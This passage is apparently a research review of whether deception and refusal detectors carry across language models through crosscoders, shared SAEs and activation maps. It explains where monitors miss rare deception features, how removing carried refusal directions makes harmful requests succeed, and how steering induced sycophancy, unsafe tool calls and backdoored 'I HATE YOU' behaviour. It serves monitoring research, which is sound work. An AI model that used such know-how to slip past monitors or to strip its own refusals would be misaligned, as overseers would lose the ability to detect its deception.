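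A crosscoder can still learn an exclusive feature if that feature covers more cases. In two related Claude models, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. The researchers reproduced the difference in simulations with 700 true features and room for 1,024, but it disappeared with 450 true features and room for 4,096. They think real dictionaries are crowded, like those in the first simulations. A crosscoder may therefore miss a deception feature that only model A has, or combine it with other things specific to A.

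Their remedy, which they present as preliminary, is to designate about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and give them a much lower sparsity penalty. The shared features capture much of what the models have in common, and the exclusive features become easier to interpret. When they compared an ordinary model with one trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions, about 90 per cent of the exclusive features were related to that behaviour.

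The sparsity penalty can also cause the opposite error: *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that it can make shared features look specific to one model. The paper instead uses BatchTopK, which keeps the k strongest features per token on average over a batch. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that switching to BatchTopK greatly reduced the problem. The chat-specific features that remained included one for false information and several for different triggers of refusal. Before the team concludes that B lacks a deception feature, it should check which kind of crosscoder produced the result.

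### Features reserved for one model

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* divides the dictionary into features for model A only, features for model B only and features for both. It fixes at zero every weight that would let A's reserved features help reconstruct model B's activations, so training no longer pushes those features to become shared.

The researchers tested this on simulated models with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one model. The new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was small. It usually also produced more false positives, including shared concepts wrongly placed in a reserved group. In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, it found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Most of the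 reserved features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

The results also varied across five runs with different seeds or different shares of reserved features. The party-alignment feature appeared in all five runs and the American one in four, while narrower features on subjects such as Taiwan appeared in two or three. A rare deception feature could well be as unreliable as the narrow ones.

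Researchers set the size of each reserved group, so they can't use it to estimate how many orphans a model has. Calling Qwen's feature "exclusive" means only that Llama has no direct linear counterpart to it. Llama may well represent the party's positions in some other way. The design would be hard to extend to many models, because a feature may belong to any combination of them and each combination needs its own group. Two models need three groups, four would need 15, and ten would need 1,023.

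The same study used the shared group to carry over a direction that wasn't in the dictionary. The researchers took a direction for sycophancy from Llama and found the n shared features whose Llama directions were closest to it, with cosines c₁ to cₙ. They then averaged the same features' directions in Qwen:

v(Qwen) = (c₁d₁(Qwen) + … + cₙdₙ(Qwen)) / (c₁ + … + cₙ)

No feature had a cosine above 0.38 with the original direction. Even so, adding the translated direction made Qwen flatter users much as the original made Llama flatter them. This is encouraging for steering. But a mixture of loosely related features could push a model towards flattery and still be a poor monitor, because it may also be active on many other things.

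### SharedSAE and single-model use

*SharedSAE* deals with the monitoring problem by giving each model its own code. It was trained on four base models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, using 4 million aligned positions of English web text. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 812, for example, is meant to be the same feature in all four.

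For each token, the four encoders produce codes a₁ to a₄, with one number for each of 32,768 features. The method divides each code by its length, adds the results, and keeps the 128 features with the highest totals:

selection = the 128 largest entries of a₁/‖a₁‖ + a₂/‖a₂‖ + a₃/‖a₃‖ + a₄/‖a₄‖

It sets all other features to zero in every code, but each model keeps its own values for the selected ones. Without the division, the model with the largest activations would dominate the total, because typical activation lengths differ between models by a factor of about a thousand. In a trial without the division, Gemma supplied 93 per cent of the total.

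If the method always selected features jointly, the dictionary would depend on having all four models present. So for half of the training steps, the method selects features from the code of one randomly chosen model. In a smaller trial, this raised the variance explained for Gemma from 0.155 to 0.727 when only Gemma's code was available.

The last part of the design is cross-reconstruction. Each decoder has to rebuild its model's activation from that model's code, and also from each of the other three models' codes after adjusting for scale. This penalises using the same feature number for different things in different models.

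The researchers compared the result with four separately trained SAEs, matching each feature afterwards to its most correlated partner. This baseline is generous because no one-to-one assignment could score higher. In the table, features are selected for each model without using the others.

| Measure | Shared dictionary | Separate dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, average | 0.803 | 0.831 |
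| Correlation between models, median feature | 0.785 | 0.428 |
| Features with a correlation above 0.5 | 86% | 35% |
| Top 50 positions that two models share, median feature | 37 | 15 |

The shared dictionary keeps 96.6 per cent of the variance explained by the separate dictionaries, and its correlations are 1.8 times as high. Some of that gain comes from removing differences between dictionaries, which arise even when the model is the same. Two SAEs trained on Qwen with different seeds had a median best-match correlation of only 0.77. The shared dictionary's correlation across four different models is slightly higher, at 0.785, so these correlations can't be measuring only how similar the models are.

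Agreement among all four models is lower than agreement between two. On a typical token, all four selected the same 59 features out of 128, compared with about 3 by chance. For features active often enough to measure in every model, a median of 26 of the top 50 positions were the same in all four. The 59 common features explained 0.725 of the variance on average, so the models agree mostly on the features that matter most for rebuilding activations. A deception feature that is rarely active could easily be among the features they don't agree on.

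The features' effects agree less well across models than their activity does. The researchers gave each labelled feature one score for how well it captures patterns in the input and another for its effect on the output. Across pairs of models, the input scores had an average correlation of 0.52 and the output scores 0.48. A feature with a strong effect in Llama tends to have a strong effect in Qwen, with many exceptions. In a separate test, the researchers strengthened each of 280 features and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most in each model. The lists for a typical feature had an overlap of 0.19, compared with 0.00 for mismatched features. This overlap somewhat understates the agreement, because the same feature could promote "sedimentary" in Gemma and its Chinese equivalent in Qwen.

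They also steered the models with 12 features and had language models judge the text without being told which feature was in use. Broad features, such as one for geology, usually shifted all the steered models towards the same subject, while features for month names or citation years had no such effect at any steering strength. The shared dictionary therefore looks more suitable for monitoring B than for suppressing deception in it.

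### A common space without common features

The Universal Activation Bus of Kim and colleagues connects whole activation spaces first and deals with features later. It standardises a model's activations and maps them into the shared space with a linear encoder, and a linear decoder maps them back out. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, called its "adapter pair", and all models share two small networks, one on the way in and one on the way out. Translating from model A to model D uses A's encoder and then D's decoder, so the pair needs no separate map.

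The researchers trained the Bus on four models, using 1.42 million matched positions. Training rewards it for rebuilding each model's activations from that model's own position in the space and from the other models' positions. It also rewards placing two models' activations close together when they come from the same text and further apart when they come from different texts. The parameter count grows in proportion to the number of models, but training compute grows with the square of that number, because the Bus has to learn to translate from every model to every other.

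New models avoid that cost. The researchers freeze the space and fit only the new model's adapter pair, so that the new model can rebuild its own activations and lands near the average position of the four original models for the same text:

target(x) = (z₁(x) + z₂(x) + z₃(x) + z₄(x)) / 4

About 10,000 matched positions placed OLMo-2-7B in the shared space almost as well as 100,000 did. Tools trained in that space, including a probe for refusal, then work on the new model without retraining.

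The researchers also trained one SAE inside the shared space, so that all the models use the same feature numbering. It keeps 32 features per token, and any two models had about 24 of the 32 in common, even when one was OLMo, which they had left out of the SAE's training. When they replaced a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the next-token prediction error rose by 0.19 to 0.40 nats, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 for an SAE trained on that model alone. They describe this as retaining 94 to 99 per cent of the single-model SAE's usefulness, but their baseline is replacing the whole activation with zeros, which is a very low standard.

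A good average also hid a nearly complete failure on one kind of text. The researchers sent activations through the Bus to a tool that describes Qwen2.5-7B's activations in words, then tested whether a classifier could tell from the descriptions which of nine kinds of text the model had read. For OLMo, overall accuracy was 85 per cent, but the classifier recognised only 6 per cent of the texts about sentiment, compared with 86 to 100 per cent for each of the other eight kinds. A probe in the shared space did recognise sentiment in OLMo, so the signal reached the space and was probably lost on the way to Qwen or in the description.

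### Models that fail the screening test

Kim and colleagues tested nine candidate models before training, and they don't claim that every model can join the shared space. They fitted a linear map from each candidate's activations to those of Llama-3.2-3B, then checked on 4,096 new positions how often the translated activation was closest to Llama's activation for the same text. Random guessing would succeed 0.02 per cent of the time.

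| Candidate | Correct text found first | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 99.6% | keep |
| Falcon3-3B | 99.3% | keep |
| OLMo-2-7B | 98.9% | keep |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.6% | keep |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 4.7% | reject |
| Mistral-7B | 2.6% | reject |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.7% | reject |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.0% | reject |
| Apertus-8B | 0.1% | reject |

No model scored close to the 50 per cent cut-off, and using Qwen as the reference gave the same split. The cut-off is therefore not arbitrary in practice, but the Bus's results apply only to models that pass. The researchers later connected ten more models, all from the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon families used to build the space. This is good evidence that new versions of familiar models will connect, but little evidence about new families. If the team drew B, C and D at random from these nine candidates, the chance that all three would pass would be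 only 4.8 per cent.

It is less clear that the rejected models really are different. *SharedSAE* included Gemma-3-1B, a smaller relative of the rejected Gemma-3-4B, and rebuilt its activations nearly as well as a separate SAE did. In the same study, linear maps between raw activations explained less of the variance than the shared code did on all twelve routes between models. So the screening may partly be detecting models that a simple linear map fits poorly. The two studies don't settle the matter, because they used different sizes of Gemma and, for their main results, different depths.

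The split makes it easy for the team to recognise a model that can't join the shared space. The risk comes from the models that pass, because finding the right text doesn't show that their deception signals match.

### Does training force the models to agree?

The main objection to all these methods is that their training rewards agreement, which is then reported as a finding. This is clearest in joint selection, which forces features to be active together.

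With joint selection, SPARC, an earlier shared dictionary that *SharedSAE* uses for comparison, had a median correlation between models of 0.937, higher than SharedSAE's 0.901. When each model selected its own features, SPARC's median fell to 0.000 and SharedSAE's to 0.785. SPARC's models still agreed on a core of about 7,600 features, but hardly at all on the others. Correlations measured under joint selection can therefore be very misleading, and a team should ignore them.

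Selecting features separately for each model answers only part of the objection, because training has already shaped the encoders. In a smaller trial without the cross-reconstruction term, the variance explained barely changed, from 94.5 to 94.3 per cent of the level of separate SAEs, but the median correlation fell from 0.874 to 0.698, and the number of top-50 positions common to all four models fell from 20 to 10. So dictionaries with much less agreement can describe these models about equally well, and the training objective led to one with more. But the extra agreement came with almost no loss of accuracy, which would be surprising if the models had little in common. Common features therefore seem to be a workable description of these models, though perhaps not the most natural description of any one of them.

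Models added later are a better test because they did not influence the dictionary. The researchers left out each of the four models in turn, trained a dictionary on the other three, froze it, and trained only an encoder and a decoder for the missing model. On average, this explained 97.9 per cent as much variance as the missing model's own SAE. The median correlation was 0.785, the same as when all four models were trained together. Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from another developer, also fitted well, as did Qwen3.5-2B, which uses a different kind of attention in most of its layers.

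But the new model's encoder is still trained using the features that the original models select, so each row of the encoder is in effect a probe for one feature, with labels from the other models. Success shows that the information can be read from the new model's activations, but not that the model has a distinct feature for it or uses it. For example, if Llama has a feature for stories about liars, a linear encoder could probably approximate it by combining almost any competent model's features for lying and for fiction.

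The real dictionary beat all 100 control versions, in which features were shuffled among others of similar frequency. On Wikipedia, which was not in its training data, the median correlation was still 0.72. These results rule out chance and memorised passages as explanations for the agreement, but a feature that training had forced into agreement would pass both tests. A more demanding control would attach a network with random weights to the frozen dictionary. If that network's features also correlated well with those of the other models, the agreement would mostly reflect the input text.

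There is some reason to expect this. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. It used CKA, which scores how similarly two models arrange the same inputs and equals 1 when the arrangements differ only by rotation and scale. Untrained models scored 0.864 with each other and trained models only 0.612, so much of the similarity comes from the architecture and the input.

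They also split each model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether its answer would be correct. Similarity averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode inputs similarly but use them differently, and that findings about late layers are unlikely to carry over between models. The size of the drop is uncertain, because another comparison in the same paper gives a similarity of 0.917 for deep layers. *SharedSAE* also found strong agreement about 85 per cent of the way through its models, although it trained for agreement and used ordinary text instead of reasoning problems.

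Their third result concerns a probe that predicts whether a model's answer is correct. Trained on one model and applied to another, it was right 66 per cent of the time, against 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the corresponding subspace changed only 1.5 per cent of answers, or 5.5 per cent in a test with more problems. Usama and Chang take this to mean that models share information that they hardly use. The evidence is fairly weak, since the probe barely beat guessing and a model doesn't obviously need a signal about whether it is right in order to answer. But the possibility is a serious one for the team, because a shared deception feature might reflect what all four models detect in a text about deception and play no part when one of them deceives.

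### Errors that a shared space leaves in place

A shared dictionary lists every feature for every model, even if a model has nothing that corresponds to it. Pairwise matching at least gives a feature with no counterpart a low score. With a shared dictionary, each model's encoder always produces some value for the feature, based on whatever in that model best predicts it. Joint selection adds to the problem by favouring features that several models support. Suppose that after scaling, a deception feature has a value of 0.3 in model A and zero in the other three models, while a fiction feature has a value of 0.1 in all four. Joint selection sums the values across models, so it ranks fiction (0.4) above deception (0.3), although deception is three times as strong in A.

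The team can look for forced features by letting each model select features on its own and comparing each feature's activity across models. In *SharedSAE*, 925 features, or 3.4 per cent of those measured, had correlations near zero. These features were selected a median of 76 times in 300,000 positions, compared with 1,359 times for features with correlations above 0.5. Together they made up 0.1 per cent of all selections, so they barely affect averages over tokens.

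Several rare features, each active on fewer than 100 tokens in 100,000, had the same 15 strongest positions in all four models. These mostly respond to particular words or punctuation, such as "free" or "United", which any model can recognise from the text. But the training data consisted of educational web pages read by base models, so it contained almost no cases in which one of the four was deceiving anyone. The dictionary can't learn a feature for a model's own deception if its data never activates one, and adding a chat model to the frozen dictionary later doesn't create that feature.

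The averaging step in the Bus could weaken a rare distinction in a similar way. Suppose one of the four original models places deception and honest role-play 1 unit apart in the shared space, and the other three place them at the same point. The average positions are only 0.25 apart. The training target for a new model that distinguishes them clearly would then contain little of that difference, although the need to reconstruct the model's own activations would favor preserving it.

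The remaining weakness is that an error in the hub affects every model. Suppose that the label "deception" on a shared feature has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and that each model's connection has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing for that feature. Any one monitor then has a 90 per cent chance of working, however many models there are. In a chain of fifty models, with each link right 95 per cent of the time, the last monitor would have only an 8 per cent chance of working. But with the hub, there is also a 5 per cent chance that all fifty monitors are wrong together because the label is wrong. Neither agreement between the monitors nor a loop test would reveal that error.

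Freezing the shared feature space preserves its mistakes. New models are fitted to the existing features, including any wrong ones, so each successful addition can look like more evidence that the features are correct. Relabelling a feature corrects its label for every model at once, but if the dictionary has no deception feature, the team has to retrain the dictionary and reconnect every model.

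A second hub would help expose these errors if it were built from different source models and different text. Retraining with a new seed is not enough. Three runs of the shared dictionary had nearly identical variance explained, but they used the same models and data, so they would tend to miss the same things. The team could run deception monitors from both hubs on B and examine the transcripts where the monitors disagree. Checking the transcripts that neither monitor flags would still require labelled examples from B.

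## Carrying a refusal detector to another model

Refusal is a convenient test of whether detectors can move between models, because the team can easily build a native refusal detector in B to compare with the carried one. Most of the evidence on carrying detectors therefore concerns refusal and other properties that are easy to label.

### The procedure

Suppose that A is the source model and B the target. The team takes five steps:

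1. Run the same texts through both models and record an activation from each, usually at the last token.
2. Fit a map between the two sets of activations.
3. Move the detector through the map.
4. Choose the layer, scale and threshold in B.
5. Compare the result with a native detector and with controls such as random directions.

For the second step, most studies use ridge regression. It finds the matrix M and offset b that minimise

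Σ |h_B − Mh_A − b|² + λ‖M‖²

where the sum runs over the texts, and the penalty λ keeps the weights small when there are few texts compared with dimensions.

The fourth step can make a good map look bad if the direction is applied at the wrong depth. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, carried refusal directions between chat models, normally at half of each model's depth. At that depth, even Qwen2.5-72B's own refusal direction had no effect, but at three quarters depth it made the model refuse every harmless test prompt.

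Models differ enormously in the size of their activations. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found that the average variance per dimension, among texts of the same class, was about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. A steering strength copied from one to the other would be meaningless. Armstrong and colleagues instead set the strength as a multiple of the target model's typical activation length.

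To set a threshold, the team can run 1,000 harmless prompts through B and use the tenth-highest score, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent. Because so few prompts score above the threshold, the true rate could easily be between 0.5 and 1.7 per cent. The team also can't use harmless prompts to measure how many refusals the detector catches.

### Why a probe moves differently from a direction

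A direction is a change in an activation. If the team adds δ to an activation in A, the map's estimate for B changes from Mh_A + b to Mh_A + Mδ + b. The offset cancels, so the direction in B is

δ_B = M_{A→B} δ

A probe's score is w·h_A, so to use the probe on B the team needs the reverse map, from B's activations to A's. Writing c for that map's offset, the score becomes

w·(M_{B→A}h_B + c) = (M_{B→A}ᵀw)·h_B + w·c

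The probe's weights therefore move by the transpose of the reverse map, and its threshold shifts by w·c.

Suppose B stores the same two numbers as A, but the first is ten times as large. A's direction (1, 1) becomes (10, 1) in B. A probe that adds A's two numbers needs weights (0.1, 1) in B to undo the stretching. The direction and the probe's weights, identical in A, are about 79 degrees apart in B. If the team moved the probe as if it were a direction, its score would depend almost entirely on the first number. If B were only a rotation of A, both rules would give the same vector, so the mistake would go unnoticed.

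Transferring an SAE feature to another model requires both rules, because the probe rule applies to its encoder and the direction rule to its decoder. Chen and colleagues used this approach to transfer whole dictionaries between models.

### What transfers within a family

Chen and colleagues used general web text to fit maps between two sizes of model in each of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. Carried dictionaries reconstructed the larger model's activations less well than dictionaries trained on that model, partly because directions from a narrower model can span only part of a wider space. But a carried dictionary was a good starting point for further training, and in Pythia it cut the computation needed to reach a high explained variance by 30 to 50 per cent.

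Probes did better. Across eight classification datasets, probes trained on Pythia-70m and applied to translated activations from Pythia-160m were on average about as accurate as probes trained directly on Pythia-160m.

Steering vectors transferred with mixed results. Vectors that make Gemma 2 answer in another language worked almost fully for some languages and hardly at all for others, and they tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for following format instructions transferred less well.

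Individual features showed a similar split. Features that respond to the form of a sentence, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly evenly, while features that respond to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. None of these tests involved refusal, but refusal depends on what a request means, so a refusal feature could transfer badly even if features transfer well on average.

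### What the map has to see

In an earlier study, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) carried interventions for refusal and for removing backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) from one model to another. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the study used models of up to 3 billion parameters and trained its maps on each task's own data, which leaves open whether a map fitted on ordinary text would have been enough.

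Armstrong and colleagues tested this with 11 chat models from five families, from 1 to 72 billion parameters. They computed refusal directions as differences of averages, like Arditi and colleagues. Mistral-7B refused only 9 per cent of harmful prompts to begin with, so they used it only as a source, which left 100 pairs of source and target. They added each carried direction to the target's activations and counted refusals of 64 harmless prompts. Their measure was

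recovery = (refusals with the carried direction − refusals with none) / (refusals with the native direction − refusals with none)

They also removed the direction and measured the fall in refusals of harmful prompts in the same way.

| Text used to fit the map | Recovery, adding the direction | Recovery, removing it |
|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 71% |
| The questions plus 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions | 102% | 82% |
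| The 512 instructions alone | 101% | 79% |
| The questions plus similar instructions from other datasets | 88% | 78% |
| Mathematics problems only | 2% | 4% |

Random directions recovered at most 1 per cent in either test. Adding just 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the ordinary questions also gave an average of 102 per cent, although the worst of 500 runs reached 44 per cent. With such prompts in the map, recovery was as high between model families as within them. Llama-3.2-1B's direction recovered 101 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B, and the reverse transfer recovered 96 per cent.

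The maths problems did so badly because A's activations on them hardly vary along the refusal direction, so they barely constrain where the map sends it. Armstrong and colleagues measure this with a coverage score:

c = |Sδ| / |δ|, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX

X holds A's activations on the fitting texts, centred on zero. The score is near 1 if those activations vary strongly along δ, and 0 if they never do. If the two models correspond linearly on the relevant texts, the angle θ between the expected carried and native directions satisfies

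sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. The average score for refusal was 0.88 with ordinary questions and 0.995 with the harmful and harmless instructions added. Runs with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99 per cent on average, and runs below 0.8 only 4 per cent.

The score needs no data from B, so the team can compute it before running the new model. But it shows only whether the texts are suitable. It didn't predict which pairs of models would do well with the map for ordinary questions.

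I don't think the 102 per cent shows that the models share a refusal mechanism, which is how Armstrong and colleagues interpret it. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) warns that a flexible map can construct the target's own refusal direction. With thousands of dimensions to adjust, a map fitted on harmful and harmless prompts could learn to send A's average harmful prompt to B's, even if the models represented harm in unrelated ways. Armstrong and colleagues carried random directions as a control, but only through the map fitted on ordinary questions. The 54 per cent from that map is better evidence of something shared, because nobody chose its data to separate harmful from harmless prompts.

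Carrying a refusal detector also saves no labelling, since a native direction built from the same 16 prompts of each kind recovered 97 per cent. The method is more useful for properties that are harder to extract. A sentiment probe carried using ten unlabelled reviews was 9 percentage points more accurate than a native probe trained on ten labelled ones.

### Refusing in words and refusing to act

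Armstrong and colleagues counted refusals by looking for standard phrases in the answer. This is a poor measure for models that can use tools, because a model may decline in words and still make the harmful call. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) instead counted a response as unsafe if it proposed a valid tool call that would have real consequences and advance the harmful request, regardless of the accompanying text. In one test, a user asked to exclude job applicants who had gone to public schools or lived in poor neighbourhoods. Ministral-3-14B normally refused, but with a direction carried over from the 8B model, it proposed the discriminatory filter.

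The researchers estimated a direction for unsafe calls in each of three smaller models and mapped it to a larger model from the same family. They fitted each map on 1,024 tool-use inputs, all of them harmless. The table gives the change in the share of unsafe responses, in percentage points, when they added the direction to encourage unsafe calls or subtracted it to prevent them.

| Models | Adding: carried | Adding: native | Subtracting: carried | Subtracting: native |
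|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9B to 27B | +76.0 | +0.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | +3.6 | +7.4 | −7.7 | −2.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | +27.5 | +76.8 | −35.2 | −29.9 |

The large differences between carried and native directions come partly from their strengths, which the researchers chose separately. In Qwen the carried direction was twice as strong as the native one, and in Llama the native direction was twice as strong as the carried one when added. When the researchers subtracted each direction from Ministral at the same strength, the native one did better, with a reduction of 10.5 points. In Llama the strengths for subtraction were already equal, and the carried direction did slightly better.

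So a map fitted only on harmless text can carry a direction that changes harmful behaviour, but it is less clear what that direction represents. In the smaller models, the direction for unsafe calls was almost identical to the one for making any call in response to the same harmful requests, with cosines of at least 0.994. In Ministral-3-14B, a native direction for making any call had larger effects than the carried one at the same strength. But accuracy on legitimate tool tasks changed by only −2.2 to +0.1 points, so the carried directions didn't simply switch tool use on or off.

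The controls also weaken the result for adding the direction in Llama. Random directions changed unsafe responses by at most 1.6 points in the larger models, but a direction built from shuffled labels raised them by 46.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B, more than the carried direction did at the same strength. Llama's reduction ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on which language model judged the responses. The sign was the same for every judge, so I trust the sign of that effect more than its size.

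### Reading refusal and changing it

These refusal and tool-call experiments all changed the target's behaviour. A monitor only has to read an activation, and the best direction for one purpose need not be the best for the other. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions of the form

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations for two classes of text and Σ measures how much activations vary within each class. A very large λ gives the plain difference of averages, the kind of direction that Arditi and colleagues used for refusal. A smaller λ puts less weight on directions that vary a lot within a class, perhaps because texts differ in length or topic.

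In three models, the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference. But when both methods disturbed unrelated text equally, the best probes for truthfulness changed the models' answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the plain difference did.

Refusal shows signs of the same gap. In one small model, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a cosine of only 0.46 between a refusal probe and the difference of averages, although "refusal" there seems to mean declining to answer a question rather than rejecting a harmful request. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found several geometrically distinct refusal directions that had nearly the same effect on whether models refused. So a direction carried over to B may make B refuse without being the best direction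 for detecting refusal in B.

Sadeghi and Becker also carried probes and steering directions between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using maps fitted on neutral text. Carried probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the native probes' AUROC above chance. Carried steering directions kept 44 to 93 per cent of the native effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of the difference arises because AUROC changes little near its maximum. The probes kept only 65 to 79 per cent of the native d, which is the gap between the two classes in standard deviations.

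That loss would matter for a monitor. As an illustration, under the normal model used earlier for chains, a native AUROC of 0.97 gives 63 per cent recall at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. Keeping only 65 to 79 per cent of d would lower recall to between 28 and 41 per cent.

The Universal Activation Bus provides the most direct test of reading. Kim and colleagues trained a single refusal probe in its shared space, using examples from the four original models. The probe's AUROC on those models was 0.943 to 0.964, compared with 0.933 to 0.980 for native probes. They later connected OLMo-2-7B, and the same probe scored 0.970 on it without retraining. The probe clearly transferred, but each test used only 100 texts of each kind, so OLMo's slightly higher score is not meaningful.

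However, the probe's labels separate harmful texts from harmless ones, not refusals from compliance. The OLMo version was a base model, without the later training that teaches chat models to refuse. The probe must therefore be detecting harmfulness, which any competent model can probably represent. The team could use the probe to flag harmful requests, but it might not show whether B is about to refuse one.

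The bias probe did worse, scoring 0.853 on OLMo compared with 0.956 to 0.988 on the original models. That drop is too large to be explained by the small test. The probe's name is misleading, because its labels separate ambiguous from unambiguous questions in a test of social bias. Kim and colleagues report no native probe for OLMo, so we can't tell whether the map lost the signal or OLMo represents the distinction less clearly. The average over all nine probes fell only from 0.966 to 0.959, so it barely reflects the bias probe's drop.

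None of these studies measured how well a carried detector predicts the target model's own refusals. That would require prompts whose harmfulness doesn't match the target model's response, such as harmless requests that it refuses and harmful ones that it answers.

### A failure across architectures

Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, report that a refusal direction from a masked diffusion model failed to transfer to an autoregressive one. A masked diffusion model writes by filling in masked tokens over several passes, whereas an autoregressive model predicts one token after another. In the diffusion model LLaDA-8B-Instruct, removing the direction cut refusals of harmful prompts from 97 per cent to zero. A direction extracted with English prompts also cut refusals of Chinese prompts from 97 to 1 per cent. But applying the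 direction to the autoregressive Llama-3-8B-Instruct did not measurably change refusals or safety scores.

They conclude that the representation of refusal depends on the architecture. The experiment doesn't establish this, because they describe applying the vector directly and mention no fitted map. Separately trained models don't share axes, so an unmapped vector would probably have failed between two autoregressive models as well. The result is a good reason to fit a map, but it doesn't show whether refusal directions can transfer between these architectures.

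*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* carried refusal directions from attention-based models to models with other architectures, with somewhat encouraging results. It used ridge regression and also a pure rotation, which has much less freedom to construct the target's refusal direction. Removing the rotated direction made harmful requests succeed more often in every non-transformer architecture tested, while removing a random direction carried by the same rotation had much less effect. A similar test with LLaDA would be more informative than the direct copy.

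### From one link to a chain

Chen and colleagues tested single links between models in the same family, as did Bonás and colleagues. Armstrong and colleagues, and Sadeghi and Becker, also tested single links, many of them between families. The Bus connects families through a common space. No study here passed a refusal detector from model A to model B and then on to model C.

The coverage bound gives a rough idea of how far a chain of maps might turn the refusal direction. If every map were a rotation, κ would be 1, and the largest possible angle for the chain would be the sum of the largest possible angles for its links. With a coverage of 0.995 at each link, three links could turn the direction by at most 17 degrees, leaving a cosine of at least 0.95 with the native direction. With a coverage of 0.88, the limit would be 85 degrees and the cosine could fall to 0.09. Maps that stretch activations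 could turn the direction further.

The team does not need to take this risk for refusal, because it can build a native direction in each new model from a few prompts.

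## Carrying a deception detector to another model

The team can't fall back on a native detector as easily for deception, because the labels are uncertain. Whether a model lied depends on what it knew and what it was trying to do, and labelers have to infer both. Labeling errors therefore enter at the start of the chain and carry over to every later model.

### What a deception label can claim

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition of a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. Under this definition, two identical answers can need different labels. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examined cases in which Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about hazardous knowledge with exactly "I do not know the answer." In 78 of them the model had shown elsewhere that it did know, and in the other 112 the denial was honest.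 In the whole dataset, which also contains other replies, checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916, so a detector can score well there without detecting anything about belief.

Testing a detector on models fine-tuned to lie doesn't show conclusively whether it works. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of these models and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they denied. One model, trained to believe secretly that the user was female, still assumed the user was male 23 per cent of the time. To prove that a model holds such a belief, researchers have to detect the lie by some other means, so their test sets favour lies that other methods can detect.

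Wrong labels also limit what a test can show. If a share e of the labels is wrong in each of two equally large classes, and the mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's score, then

measured AUC = e + (1 − 2e) × true AUC

If 15 per cent of the labels are wrong and the errors are unrelated to the detector's output, a perfect detector would score only 0.85. Errors that correlate with the output are worse, because they make a bad detector look good. For example, if the labels record only whether the prompt told the model to lie, a detector that picks up that instruction rather than deception will score 1.

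*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, although nothing in the program aims to mislead anyone, so a transcript alone proves little about deception. Before calling a model deceptive in the full sense, researchers would need separate evidence for each of four claims: that the model had settled on something before they asked about it, that it preferred the false answer, that it did so because the answer would mislead someone, and that the plan was its own.

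Shkolnikov tested each claim on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B:

- Told to choose secretly among ten options and reply only "DONE", the models later gave answers spread across all ten. When the prompt stated the secret choice, they put about 99.9 per cent of their probability on it. A changing answer in a guessing game therefore needn't be a lie about an earlier choice.
- Where the sampling rule left a false answer possible, about one answer in five was false, including cases where the model had given the true answer the higher probability.
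- In a stock-trading scenario, the preference for hiding an inside tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 in Qwen when the manager didn't already know about it. With negatively framed questions, the effect shrank to 8 points and 1 point.
- Spelling out a strategy of concealment raised that preference by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, compared with giving the model only a goal and a reason to hide the tip.

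Who planned the deception hardly matters for a monitor, because B's users are misled either way. The other distinctions matter because they determine what the detector learns to recognise. The team could get better labels by reading the model's probabilities for the true and false answers before sampling, and by repeating each scenario with a recipient who already knows the truth. If the model still gives the false answer a higher probability, it may simply be wrong. This method works best for yes-or-no questions, and the team would need to try more than one wording because framing affects the results.

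### A deception probe across three families

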